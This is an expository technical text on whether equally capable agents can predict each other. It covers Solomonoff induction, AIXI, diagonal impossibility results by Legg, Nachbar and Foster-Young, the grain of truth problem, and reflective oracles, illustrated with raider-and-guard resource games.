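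Stopping at a fixed level of reasoning is reasonable when there is evidence about how far the opponent looks ahead. It is harder to justify when the opponent is as capable as the agent, because a level-k player always assumes that the other is one step behind. If two level-2 players met, each would wrongly take the other for a level-1 player. Banks also describes the *mirror equilibrium*, in which the player assumes that the opponent analyses the problem in the same way and looks for mutually consistent beliefs. This removes the arbitrary stopping point, but it brings back equilibrium as an assumption about how the opponent thinks.

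### Where an accurate prior comes from

A prior is enough to make the agent's choice well defined, apart from ties. In one Bit Universe example, the agent could finish with 3 by taking energy from region *h* or with 1 by staying out, but a retaliating owner would leave it with nothing. If the agent assigns a probability *r* to retaliation, taking the energy is worth

3(1 − r)

so the agent takes it whenever *r* is below two thirds. Kadane and Larkey are right that this calculation needs no game theory.

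The agent does need a good estimate of *r*. If it puts *r* at 0.5, it expects to get 1.5 by taking the energy. But if the owner retaliates nine times out of ten, the agent gets 0.3 on average, less than a third of what it would have had by staying out. Unlike the chance of rain, *r* may depend on the agent's own estimate of it. That estimate affects whether the agent will come, and the owner may decide whether to prepare a reprisal by estimating whether the agent will come. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's point about data that aren't dead, and it holds even if one accepts probabilities for single events.

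Harsanyi's assumption of mutual rationality and Aumann's common prior would both restrict *r*, but only if they hold for this agent and this owner. Two agents designed by different people and trained on different data have no particular reason to start with the same prior. The agent would have to base its estimate on evidence about the owner, and an equally capable owner may be revising its own estimate of the agent at the same time.

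## Can a general predictor predict agents as capable as itself?

An agent with no special knowledge of its rivals could start with very broad beliefs and correct them through observation. Its estimate of the chance of retaliation might be poor at first, but it would improve as the agent watched how the owner behaved. With broad enough beliefs, the agent could treat weather, machines and people in the same way, as general-purpose prediction requires. But the beliefs would also have to cover rivals as capable as the agent itself.

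### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

The most general predictor that anyone has worked out mathematically is Ray Solomonoff's, from the 1960s. It watches a sequence of symbols and forecasts the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the sequence, including programs that use random numbers. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If ν(x) is the probability that program ν produces the string *x*, the predictor's own probability for *x* is

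ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(x)

where w(ν) is the program's weight. As symbols arrive, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

If the sequence involves no chance, the predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose it always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that were also wrong, and these drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *k* mistakes it is at most 2^−k. The program producing the sequence never drops out and keeps its weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so *k* can't be larger than ℓ. For example, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence produced by a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence is.

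There is a similar guarantee for random sequences of 0s and 1s. At each step, take the gap between the predictor's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. If the source is program μ, the expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most

½ · ln(1/w(μ))

Because the sum is finite, the gaps shrink towards zero.

Both guarantees require the predictor to give the real source some weight. For example, a simpler predictor might give weight only to sources that produce each symbol by an independent toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, this predictor settles on a probability of about one half for each symbol and never learns the pattern.

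No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because calculating ξ exactly requires knowing which programs will go on producing symbols and which will run forever without producing another. Legg remarks in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that sequence prediction might count as solved if the predictor were computable.

*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter devised, turns the predictor into an agent. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. If V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, AIXI follows the policy that maximises

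Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

AIXI has no separate concept of another agent, and against many opponents it doesn't need one. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a game and the other players' strategies are computable, a single program can simulate them all. AIXI's hypotheses already include that program, so it would learn to predict a chess program's moves the same way it would learn to predict the tides.

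The guarantee covers only the results of actions that AIXI takes. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) explain that such an agent avoids actions it believes are dangerous, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief. An AIXI that initially expects a harmless neighbour to retaliate fiercely might leave that neighbour alone forever.

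A rival that is itself an AIXI causes a deeper problem. AIXI isn't computable, so no program does what it does in every situation. The first AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains a second one, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The first might still predict the second by luck. If the second ended up grabbing every day, a very short program could produce the same behaviour, and the first would soon learn to expect it. But nothing ensures that two such agents settle into a simple pattern.

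More limited agents have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent considers every program of up to 100 bits and gives each one a second of computing time per forecast. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, and an agent that runs them all needs far more than a second, so it can't be one of them. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which is impossible for two rivals who are each part of the other's environment.

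### Doing whatever the predictor thinks less likely

For any computable predictor, Legg constructs a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The program that produces the sequence runs the predictor on the symbols so far, then outputs the opposite of the predictor's forecast. This is a *diagonal argument*, a method for showing that a list or procedure must leave something out.

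For example, take a predictor that names whichever symbol has been more common so far, and names 0 if there is a tie.

| Round | Symbols so far | Forecast | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent defeats this rule with the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. Many other rules would learn to predict this sequence, but for each of them there is another opponent that defeats it.

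Giving probabilities doesn't help the predictor much. The opponent can simulate the predictor closely enough to estimate the probability it assigns to each symbol, then choose the less likely one. Legg concludes that the predictor then does no better than random guessing.

The argument doesn't depend on computability. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) studies players who each try to predict the other while choosing their own best strategy. A working version of the article considers any rule that uses the history of a game to forecast the opponent's next move. If the opponent always goes left when the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and always goes right otherwise, the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. Solomonoff's predictor has such an opponent too, though not a computable one. No computer program can keep fooling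 the predictor, but a rival with the same powers of calculation could.

A rival will try to confound the predictor only if it has a reason to, and in some conflicts it does. In the earlier example of a raider and a guard, if the raider's program were deterministic, a guard with a copy of it could work out where the raider was going and always get there first, leaving the raider with nothing. The raider could avoid this by randomising with the equilibrium probabilities, but an agent that maximises expected utility against its own forecast has no reason to do so unless its options have equal expected utility.

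### How complex does a good predictor have to be?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a predictor's complexity can be defined in the same way. A very simple predictor can sometimes learn a very complex sequence. Legg's example is a predictor that always predicts 0. If the sequence is a long random string followed by endless 0s, every prediction after the random string is correct.

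No simple predictor can learn *all* complex sequences. Legg proves that if a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its own complexity is at least *n*, give or take a constant. The proof uses the diagonal opponent:

1. The opponent produces a sequence that the predictor never learns, so the complexity of this sequence must be greater than *n*.
2. The opponent's program is just the predictor's program with a few added instructions to reverse the forecast. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
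3. It follows that the predictor's complexity can be at most slightly below *n*.

This is close to the best possible result, because Legg also describes a predictor that learns all of these sequences and has a complexity of only about *n* plus a small multiple of log *n*. It stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce infinite sequences. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol using one whose output matches the sequence so far. After enough rounds, only programs with the right continuation still match. This takes an enormous amount of computing time, since the number of programs doubles with every extra bit.

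The theorem rules out a short predictor that works against every complex rival. It doesn't settle whether two equally complex agents could predict each other, partly because the constant matters when their complexities are so close, and partly because a complex agent may behave in simple ways. Similar results hold for measures of complexity that count computing time or memory, as long as reversing a single bit takes little of either. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors above a moderate level of complexity.

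### The grain of truth problem

It would be enough for an agent to predict the rivals it could reasonably expect to meet, rather than every conceivable rival. If these rivals are as capable as the agent, they include some that choose their policies by the same kind of reasoning. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a set of policies that lets all the players make such predictions at once.

Wyeth and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *P* be a set of policies and *G* a set of games. Pick a player *i*, a game from *G*, and a policy from *P* for each of the other players. Together these form player *i*'s subjective environment, σᵢ. Let ξᵢ be player *i*'s beliefs about its environment. Then *P* and *G* contain a grain of truth if, for every player, every game in *G* and every choice of the others' policies from *P*,

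σᵢ ≪ ξᵢ and some Bayes-optimal policy for ξᵢ is in *P*.

The symbol ≪ stands for *absolute continuity*, which here means that anything with a positive probability in the real environment also has a positive probability under the player's beliefs. An easy way to ensure this is to give every combination of game and policies a positive weight. This is possible whenever the combinations can be put in a list, for instance by giving the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on.

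Either half of the definition is easy to satisfy alone. If *P* contains all policies, it contains the Bayes-optimal ones, but the diagonal argument shows that there are too many for any beliefs to cover. If *P* contains only the computable policies, AIXI's weights cover them all, but AIXI's own policy isn't in the set. Both halves hold if *P* contains just one Nash equilibrium policy for each player, but then the players have nothing left to learn. The only known solutions were small examples until 2016, when Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set that includes every computable policy.

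### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). Its main theorem concerns games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every past move and chooses a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. If actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's beliefs, all the players learn to forecast the game accurately. For any small number ε, play also closely resembles an ε-*Nash equilibrium* from some point on, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

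The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational. This is a big improvement on Aumann's argument for equilibrium, which relied on a common prior. Here the players can disagree about almost everything, provided that nobody has ruled out what actually happens.

*Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on this kind of model, explains two limits of the theorem. First, the players learn to forecast only the moves that occur, so one of them may be wrong forever about how another would respond to a move that nobody makes. Second, play approaches an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, and there may be very many such equilibria. If the players care enough about the future, these can range from lasting peace to constant fighting.

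Kalai and Lehrer's own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs applied daily, each player gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both grab, and 5 if it grabs alone. Each player picks a date to start grabbing, which may be "never". It holds back until that date, or until the day after the other player first grabs if that comes sooner, and then grabs every day. The set *P* consists of these policies, one for each date.

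A best response to any beliefs about the other player's date is also in *P*. Once somebody has grabbed, the other player will grab every day from then on, so grabbing is the best reply. Before that, a player only has to decide when to grab first, which is a choice of date.

Suppose that each day's payoff is worth 90% as much as the previous day's, and that A sees a 90% chance that B's date is day 10 and a 10% chance that B never grabs first. Counted from day 9, A's plans have these values:

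| A's plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Grab on day 9 | 14.0 |
| Grab on day 10 | 12.4 |
| Never grab first | 13.0 |

A does best to grab on day 9, just before it expects B to. If it grabbed a day earlier, it would lose a day of peace. If A instead gave day 10 a probability of 10% and "never" 90%, the last plan would be worth 28.1 and A would never grab first. Both plans are in *P*, and very small weights on all the other dates would not change A's choice in either case. If both players give every date some weight, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and the players either hold back forever or both end up grabbing.

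Leike and colleagues point out that the example stops working if one adds a single policy, *tit-for-tat*, which holds back on the first day and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose A expects B to grab on the first day, so A grabs, but B holds back. If A now thinks B is likely enough to be playing tit-for-tat, its best plan is to hold back for a day while B retaliates, in the hope that both will hold back from then on. No policy in the enlarged set grabs first and then holds back in this way, so A's best response is outside the set of policies that B considers possible.

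### Broad beliefs and best responses

Nachbar showed that this happens in many games. One example is *matching pennies*, a contest like that of the raider and the guard, except that the two stores, east and west, are equally valuable. The guard wins if they choose the same store, and the raider wins if they don't. Suppose each player is sure that the other goes east every day, goes west every day, or tosses a fair coin each day to decide. If each player gives all three policies some weight, it can learn to predict any of them.

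But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a good player would watch its opponent and adapt. Suppose that both go east on the first day. The guard now thinks it more likely that the raider always goes east, so the guard stays there. The raider draws the same conclusion about the guard and goes west, where it succeeds every day from then on. By the end of the second day, the guard has seen the raider go both east and west, which only the coin can explain. Against a coin, the east store is as good a choice as the west, so the guard can stay in the east forever, losing every day while believing that the raider chooses at random.

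Adding more policies doesn't solve the problem. If the guard believes the raider remembers at most the last ten days, the guard's best response needs a memory longer than ten days. If each player believes the other goes east with some fixed but unknown probability, each keeps adjusting its choices to what it has learned, so neither uses a fixed probability. In a later version of the argument, Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that he is "more sophisticated than his opponent".

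Nachbar's 1997 theorem makes the conflict exact. It starts from a set of "conventional" strategies for each player, such as all those below some limit of complexity. The sets have to be *neutral*, which involves five conditions:

- They do not depend on the players' payoffs.
- They treat the two players alike, and also treat actions alike apart from their names.
- If a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
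- A player with more available actions does not have fewer conventional strategies.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't and that always picks an action the first might have picked.

If neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both are impatient enough, then no beliefs allow both players to predict all the conventional strategies and also have a conventional best response. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, this is true however patient the players are.

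The proof for matching pennies runs as follows:

1. Take any conventional strategy *s* for the guard that doesn't randomise. The raider has a strategy *s′* that works out where *s* will send the guard and goes to the other store, so the guard loses every day.
2. Suppose that the guard could learn to predict *s′*. It would then see that it was about to lose and would do better by abandoning *s*. So if *s* is a best response to the guard's beliefs, the guard can't learn to predict *s′*.
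3. But *s′* is only a trivial variant of *s*, with the choice of store reversed. By neutrality it is conventional, so the guard should be able to predict it.

Therefore *s* isn't a best response. A conventional strategy that randomises can't be one either. If it were, every definite strategy that picks only from the same actions would be equally good, and at least one of these is conventional.

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives a more general theorem, which also covers players who randomise and settle for a nearly best response. It shows that in a large class of games, no beliefs and sets of strategies meet three conditions at once:

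- *Learnability.* If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict how the game will go.
- *Diversity.* If a strategy is in one of the sets, so are certain variations on it.
- *Consistency.* Each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

Wyeth and colleagues say that the affected games meet two conditions. First, no player has a weakly dominant action in a single round. Second, the most a player can guarantee itself without randomising is less than what it gets from its best response when the others play to keep that payoff as low as possible. For the raider facing stores worth 3 and 1, these amounts are 0 and 3/4.

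Nachbar's result still allows two players to predict each other perfectly well if they start out in equilibrium, and it doesn't imply that players are even likely to fail. But their beliefs must then leave out strategies that are no stranger or more complicated than the ones they include, so the players have partly coordinated before the game begins. In the 1996 working version of the first article, Nachbar also concludes more generally that the principle "whatever is optimal for me I should believe possible for my opponent" leads to a paradox if taken strictly enough. Yet one would want a capable agent to apply this principle to its equals.

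### Rivals with unknown payoffs

Nachbar's theorems apply to Bayesian players whose beliefs are reasonably broad. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume instead that each player is unsure of the other's exact payoffs. They make no assumption about the players' initial beliefs or how the players learn from what they see.

Their argument is simplest for players who care only about the current day. Suppose again that a raider and a guard contest a rich store and a poor one, and that neither knows exactly how much the other values each store.

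1. If both players make definite choices and both predict well, the guard goes to the raider's store and the raider goes to the store without the guard. They can't both succeed, so if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.
2. A rational player randomises only if its two options are worth exactly the same to it.
3. A player's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. By any given day, only finitely many sequences of moves are possible, so there are only finitely many forecasts it could have reached.
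4. Each of these forecasts produces a tie only if the player's payoffs satisfy an exact equation. If the payoffs come from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of the equations is zero.

For example, if the raider thinks that the guard is at the rich store with probability 3/4, it expects the same value from both stores only if the rich store is worth exactly three times as much as the poor one. If the raider values the stores at 3.01 and 1, it expects 0.7525 from the rich store and 0.75 from the poor one, so it goes to the rich one every time. The guard would then have to predict a definite choice, which brings back the problem from the first step, so on any given day at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

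Foster and Young's full theorem covers players who plan ahead. It starts from a finite, two-player, zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play starts, a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, is added to each payoff, and each player is told only its own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, may discount the future at any rate, and learn only from the moves they see. If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes.

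The proof is harder in this case because a patient player may accept a loss today in exchange for later gains. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to come out far ahead, since their interests are almost directly opposed. If either player's move became nearly certain, the other could exploit it to gain more than this limit allows. So both would have to randomise for many days in a row, which requires exact ties in expected payoff between long plans. Such ties again have probability zero.

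The result is weaker for other kinds of games. If the random amounts added are normally distributed, and so can be arbitrarily large, there is a positive probability in any game that someone never learns to predict. But this is mainly because the changes might turn the game into one like the raider's.

The result has limited practical importance because it depends on perfect rationality. A raider that didn't care about a difference of 0.0025 units could randomise, and a guard could then predict the odds of each move. *Belief Learning* reports that players who use *fictitious play*, a common learning rule, but settle for nearly best responses approach an approximate equilibrium in every game of pure conflict. Under this rule, players forecast an opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. The continuous range of payoffs also matters. The theorem would not apply if the players'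 actual payoffs had a positive probability from the start, as they might if payoffs were always whole numbers of pennies.

An outside observer may also miss the failure. Foster and Young note that the players' average behaviour can match an equilibrium even though neither can forecast the other's next move. An economist who studied a thousand raids might find the rich store guarded about three quarters of the time and conclude that the theory works, but that average would be little help to a raider choosing a store on a particular night.

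In some learning methods, a player's behaviour doesn't depend directly on the other player's payoffs. According to *Belief Learning*, a diagonal argument shows that no such method lets players both choose best responses and learn to predict each other in every game. This applies to a general-purpose predictor that works the same way whether or not other agents are present, because it doesn't treat their payoffs specially. To do better, it would have to recognise that it was dealing with an agent that had goals.

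### Easier rivals

Prediction can still succeed in many cases despite these results. Solomonoff's predictor can learn to predict any computable rival, and Legg's construction gives a computable predictor for all sequences up to a chosen level of complexity. An agent with much more computing power than its rivals could therefore learn to predict them, though they might not be able to predict it.

Equally capable agents can also predict each other if each has good reason to consider only a few policies. The players in Kalai and Lehrer's example succeed because each correctly believes that the other follows one of the policies with a date. Two states that had signed a treaty with a fixed expiry date might be in a similar position. A single plausible exception, such as a state that breaks the treaty and then apologises, would put them back in the situation that Leike and colleagues describe.

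Some games require little prediction. If one action is best whatever the other player does, a rational player takes it every time, and the other soon learns to expect it. The same holds if the players can repeatedly rule out actions that are always worse than some alternative, given the actions that remain, until each has only one left. *Belief Learning* notes that play in such games converges to equilibrium even if each player expects the other to repeat its last move. In a prisoner's dilemma over a resource, players who care only about the present both grab it from the first day. Each can predict the other perfectly from the second day, so their conflict isn't caused by a failure of prediction.

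## How do reflective oracles make mutual prediction consistent?

The impossibility theorems apply to agents that predict each other unaided. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested an imaginary aid, the *reflective oracle*, as a starting point for adding rivals to the resource model. They credit the core of their model to Benya Fallenstein, who also helped to invent reflective oracles.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute itself. A *halting oracle*, for example, reports whether a given ordinary program will eventually stop. Two agents with halting oracles could predict every ordinary program but not each other, because the diagonal argument applies again to programs that use the oracle. A stronger oracle doesn't solve this problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that programs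 with the stronger oracle can compute the best predictor for the old class, but the best predictor for their own, larger class is again just beyond what they can compute.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this hierarchy by using a single oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. To stay consistent, the oracle sometimes has to answer at random.

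### Queries and answers

A query consists of a program M and a threshold *p*, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and for now suppose that it always stops and outputs either 0 or 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. An oracle is reflective if it answers every such query by these rules:

- If P(M = 1) > p, it answers 1.
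- If P(M = 1) < p, it answers 0.
- If P(M = 1) = p, it may give either answer, with any probabilities.

Each call is independent of the others, even if a program repeats a query. An oracle is therefore fully described by its probability of answering 1 to each query.

The hardest case for an ordinary predictor is a program that receives a prediction of its own output and then outputs the opposite. Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs 1 minus the oracle's answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, and M would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, and M would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to give either answer and can choose between them at random with equal probability. M then outputs 1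 half the time, which matches that probability.

The oracle also remains consistent if the threshold is changed to 0.3. It then answers 1 with probability 0.7, so M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, again exactly the threshold. A program can estimate any probability to any desired precision by trying one threshold after another, but it can't confirm the exact value, because the oracle's answers at that threshold may be random. The diagonal argument works only if the oracle gives a definite forecast for the program to contradict, and in these cases it doesn't.

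Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat M's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.8, as long as it uses the same number for every threshold. In effect, it divides the remaining probability of 0.3 between the two outputs.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle must be right about infinitely many programs at once, many of which consult it about each other. The proof that this is possible resembles the argument for the contrary program above. Let *x* be the oracle's probability of answering 1 to that program's query, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. The correct answer is 1 if *x* is below 1/2 and 0 if *x* is above 1/2, so *x* would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is impossible. If *x* is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability,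 including 1/2, so this value is consistent. Without this freedom, the correct value would jump from 1 to 0 as *x* passed 1/2 and would never equal *x*.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply this reasoning to all programs together:

1. Make an infinite table that gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query and each program's probability of outputting 1.
2. For any such table, find all the tables it permits. In a permitted table, the oracle's answers have to be right for the program probabilities in the original, with complete freedom at the thresholds. Each program's probability has to follow from its next step. If that step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, for example, the probability is a weighted average over the possible results.
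3. Every table permits at least one table. If it permits two tables, it also permits every average of them, and the permitted tables satisfy a continuity condition.
4. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some table permits itself. Its entries for the oracle describe a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that games have Nash equilibria, and such equilibria can themselves be used to construct oracles. For suitable finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with a player for each query. The player for the query (M, *p*) receives M's probability of outputting 1 if the player chooses 1, and *p* if it chooses 0. Other players copy these choices so that a program can call the oracle several times. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle that is reflective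 on those queries.

### Matching pennies with one oracle

In matching pennies, the guard and the raider each pick the east or west store. The guard wins if they pick the same one, and the raider wins if they don't. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and both agents have the same oracle and each other's programs.

Each agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ · (value of going east − value of going west)

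The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when east is the better choice. The agent queries the oracle about E with a threshold of 1/2 and goes east if the answer is 1. To estimate the two values, E has to simulate the other agent's choice. That choice takes only one call to the oracle, so the two programs don't simulate each other forever.

The guard goes east with probability *g* and the raider with probability *r*. The guard gets *r* on average by going east and 1 − *r* by going west, so its E outputs 1 with probability *r*. The raider's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − *g*.

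If *r* were above 1/2, the oracle would send the guard east every time. The raider's E would then always output 0, so the oracle would send the raider west, which contradicts the assumption. If *r* were below 1/2, the guard would always go west and the raider would always go east, which is also a contradiction. So *r* is 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that *g* is too. The 50–50 mixture comes from the oracle, since each agent only asks which store is better and follows the answer.

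If the stores are worth 3 and 1 instead, the oracle produces the earlier equilibrium odds, in which the guard goes to the rich store three quarters of the time and the raider goes there a quarter of the time. The raider has no reason of its own to keep to these odds, but any other odds would make one of the oracle's answers about the two agents wrong.

### Different oracles, different equilibria

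Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. For every Nash equilibrium of the game, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

The earlier example of two friends, who get 2 each by meeting at the park or 1 each by meeting at the station, shows what this means. The park is the better choice for either friend if the other goes there with a probability above one third. Three kinds of oracle are therefore consistent:

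| How often the oracle sends each friend to the park | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always | They meet at the park | 2 |
| Never | They meet at the station | 1 |
| One time in three | They miss each other four times in nine | 2/3 |

The friends run the same programs in every row and predict each other correctly. Only the oracle differs.

The choice of oracle matters more when the agents' interests conflict. In the earlier example of the well, under one oracle A pushes ahead and gets 3 while B waits and gets 1. Under a second oracle the roles are reversed, and under a third each agent pushes ahead half the time. A's abilities and goals don't explain why it gets 3 under the first oracle and 1 under the second.

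### Reflective AIXI

These one-shot agents know the game and each other's programs. AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, has to learn about its environment, but its hypotheses don't include environments containing other AIXIs. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces these hypotheses with programs that can consult a reflective oracle.

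The change also deals with hypotheses that run forever. A predictor can find the binary digits of *q*, the probability the oracle assigns to a program's outputting 1, by querying the oracle with thresholds of 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Before using each digit it tosses a coin, and it outputs the digit and stops on heads or moves to the next digit on tails. It therefore outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, which makes its total probability of outputting 1 exactly *q*. The predictor stops even if the original program would not have.

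The reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff's predictor picks a program at random according to its prior weight and works out the probability that the program would have produced the data so far. It accepts the program with that probability and uses it to produce the next symbol. If it rejects the program, it starts again. Because the predictor is a program that consults the oracle, it is one of its own hypotheses.

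Reflective Solomonoff induction learns to predict any sequence that a probabilistic program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. This includes a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, in which case the predictor settles on a probability of 1/2. Reflective AIXI considers environments generated by the same kind of program, some of which contain other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such an environment, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues add that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems will have to be uncertain about some mathematical facts when they predict each other.

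Kusum's recent results show that such a predictor can also learn the regular part of a sequence when the rest is irregular. Suppose every second symbol repeats the one before it and the other symbols follow no computable rule. The predictor learns to forecast the repeated symbols, whereas the standard form of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to do so. Similarly, an agent could learn to expect that a rival will retaliate after a seizure if the rival always does so, even if its other behaviour is unpredictable.

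### Leike and colleagues' solution

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues use the set of all policies and environments that programs with a given reflective oracle can compute. A Bayesian mixture of all these environments, with the oracle filling in any missing probability, is also in the set. So is an optimal policy for each environment, because choosing the better of two actions takes only one oracle query. A Bayesian agent can therefore assign positive probability to rivals that reason exactly as it does.

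Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. A quantity *f* is limit-computable if an ordinary program φ can produce a series of estimates with

φ(k) → f as k → ∞

One can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough. But there is no general way to tell how long is enough. For example, a program can test whether another program halts by running it and reporting "no" until the other program halts, then "yes" forever. The report is eventually right in every case, but a "no" after a million steps may still change to "yes".

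The algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage *k* it assigns probabilities, in multiples of 2^−k, to the first *k* queries on a list. It checks the assignment by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps. It then searches for a more precise assignment that covers one more query, and goes back to revise earlier choices if it can't find one. Each stage has finitely many possible assignments, so the algorithm revises each stage's choice only finitely many times, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle.

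In this respect, reflective agents are easier to approximate than the original AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although a version that only has to be nearly optimal is limit-computable.

### Why Bayesian players can stay stuck

A grain of truth doesn't ensure that agents play well if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a guard and a raider play matching pennies forever without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. The guard repeats the pattern east, east, west, and the raider always goes east, so the guard wins two thirds of the time. Each could do better by studying the other's moves. But each starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine will earn it zero reward forever, so neither experiments, and they never reach an equilibrium.

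Such *dogmatic priors* come from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI behave very badly. The players' beliefs are consistent, and each player gives the truth some weight.

*Thompson sampling* makes an agent experiment more. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were certain that this environment is the real one. Then it updates its probabilities and draws again. How long it keeps each draw depends on how much it cares about the future. If each day's reward counts for 10% less than the previous day's, for example, the first 44 days account for 99% of the total weight it gives to future reward.

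Suppose an agent thinks its neighbour has a 10% chance of being harmless and a 90% chance of being fierce. A Bayes-optimal agent might stay away forever, but a Thompson-sampling agent acts as if the neighbour were harmless about one time in ten, so it eventually finds out whether that is true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective environments, then for any small ε, the probability that each plays within ε of its best response tends to 1.

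### Known and unknown games

Leike and colleagues also said that their set of policies satisfies the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in which Bayesian players who know a repeated game learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say the earlier paper neither stated nor proved this fully correctly. They supply a proof and drop the earlier paper's requirement that players know their opponents are Bayesian.

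| | Bayesian players | Thompson-sampling players |
|---|---|---|
| The game | Repeats the same round forever | Any computable game, repeated or not |
| What they know at first | The rules, their own payoffs and all past moves | Not even that other players exist |
| How they act | Best response to all their beliefs at once | Best response to one environment drawn from their beliefs |
| Result | Play almost certainly comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium | The probability that each is near its best response tends to 1 |

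For Bayesian players, Wyeth and colleagues construct a single mixed policy ζ that gives some weight to every policy π in the set:

ζ ≥ c · π, for some positive number *c* that depends on π

Each player treats every opponent as if it followed ζ and plays a best response. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to choose each side about half the time. Their choices can be random because the best response in the set relies on the oracle to break ties. A Bayesian player also always has a best response that involves no randomness, but that one is not generally in the set.

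In both cases, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players may stay wrong about moves that nobody makes. A threat that has always deterred the other players could therefore be a bluff that they never discover.

### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The reflective set violates the last of Nachbar's conditions, which requires the set to contain a deterministic stand-in for every policy that randomises. A stand-in only takes actions that the randomising policy might take. Consider a policy that on day *t* asks the oracle what the *t*-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set is somewhere on the list, and on the day matching its position it takes an action that the opposing policy never would, so it can't be a stand-in.

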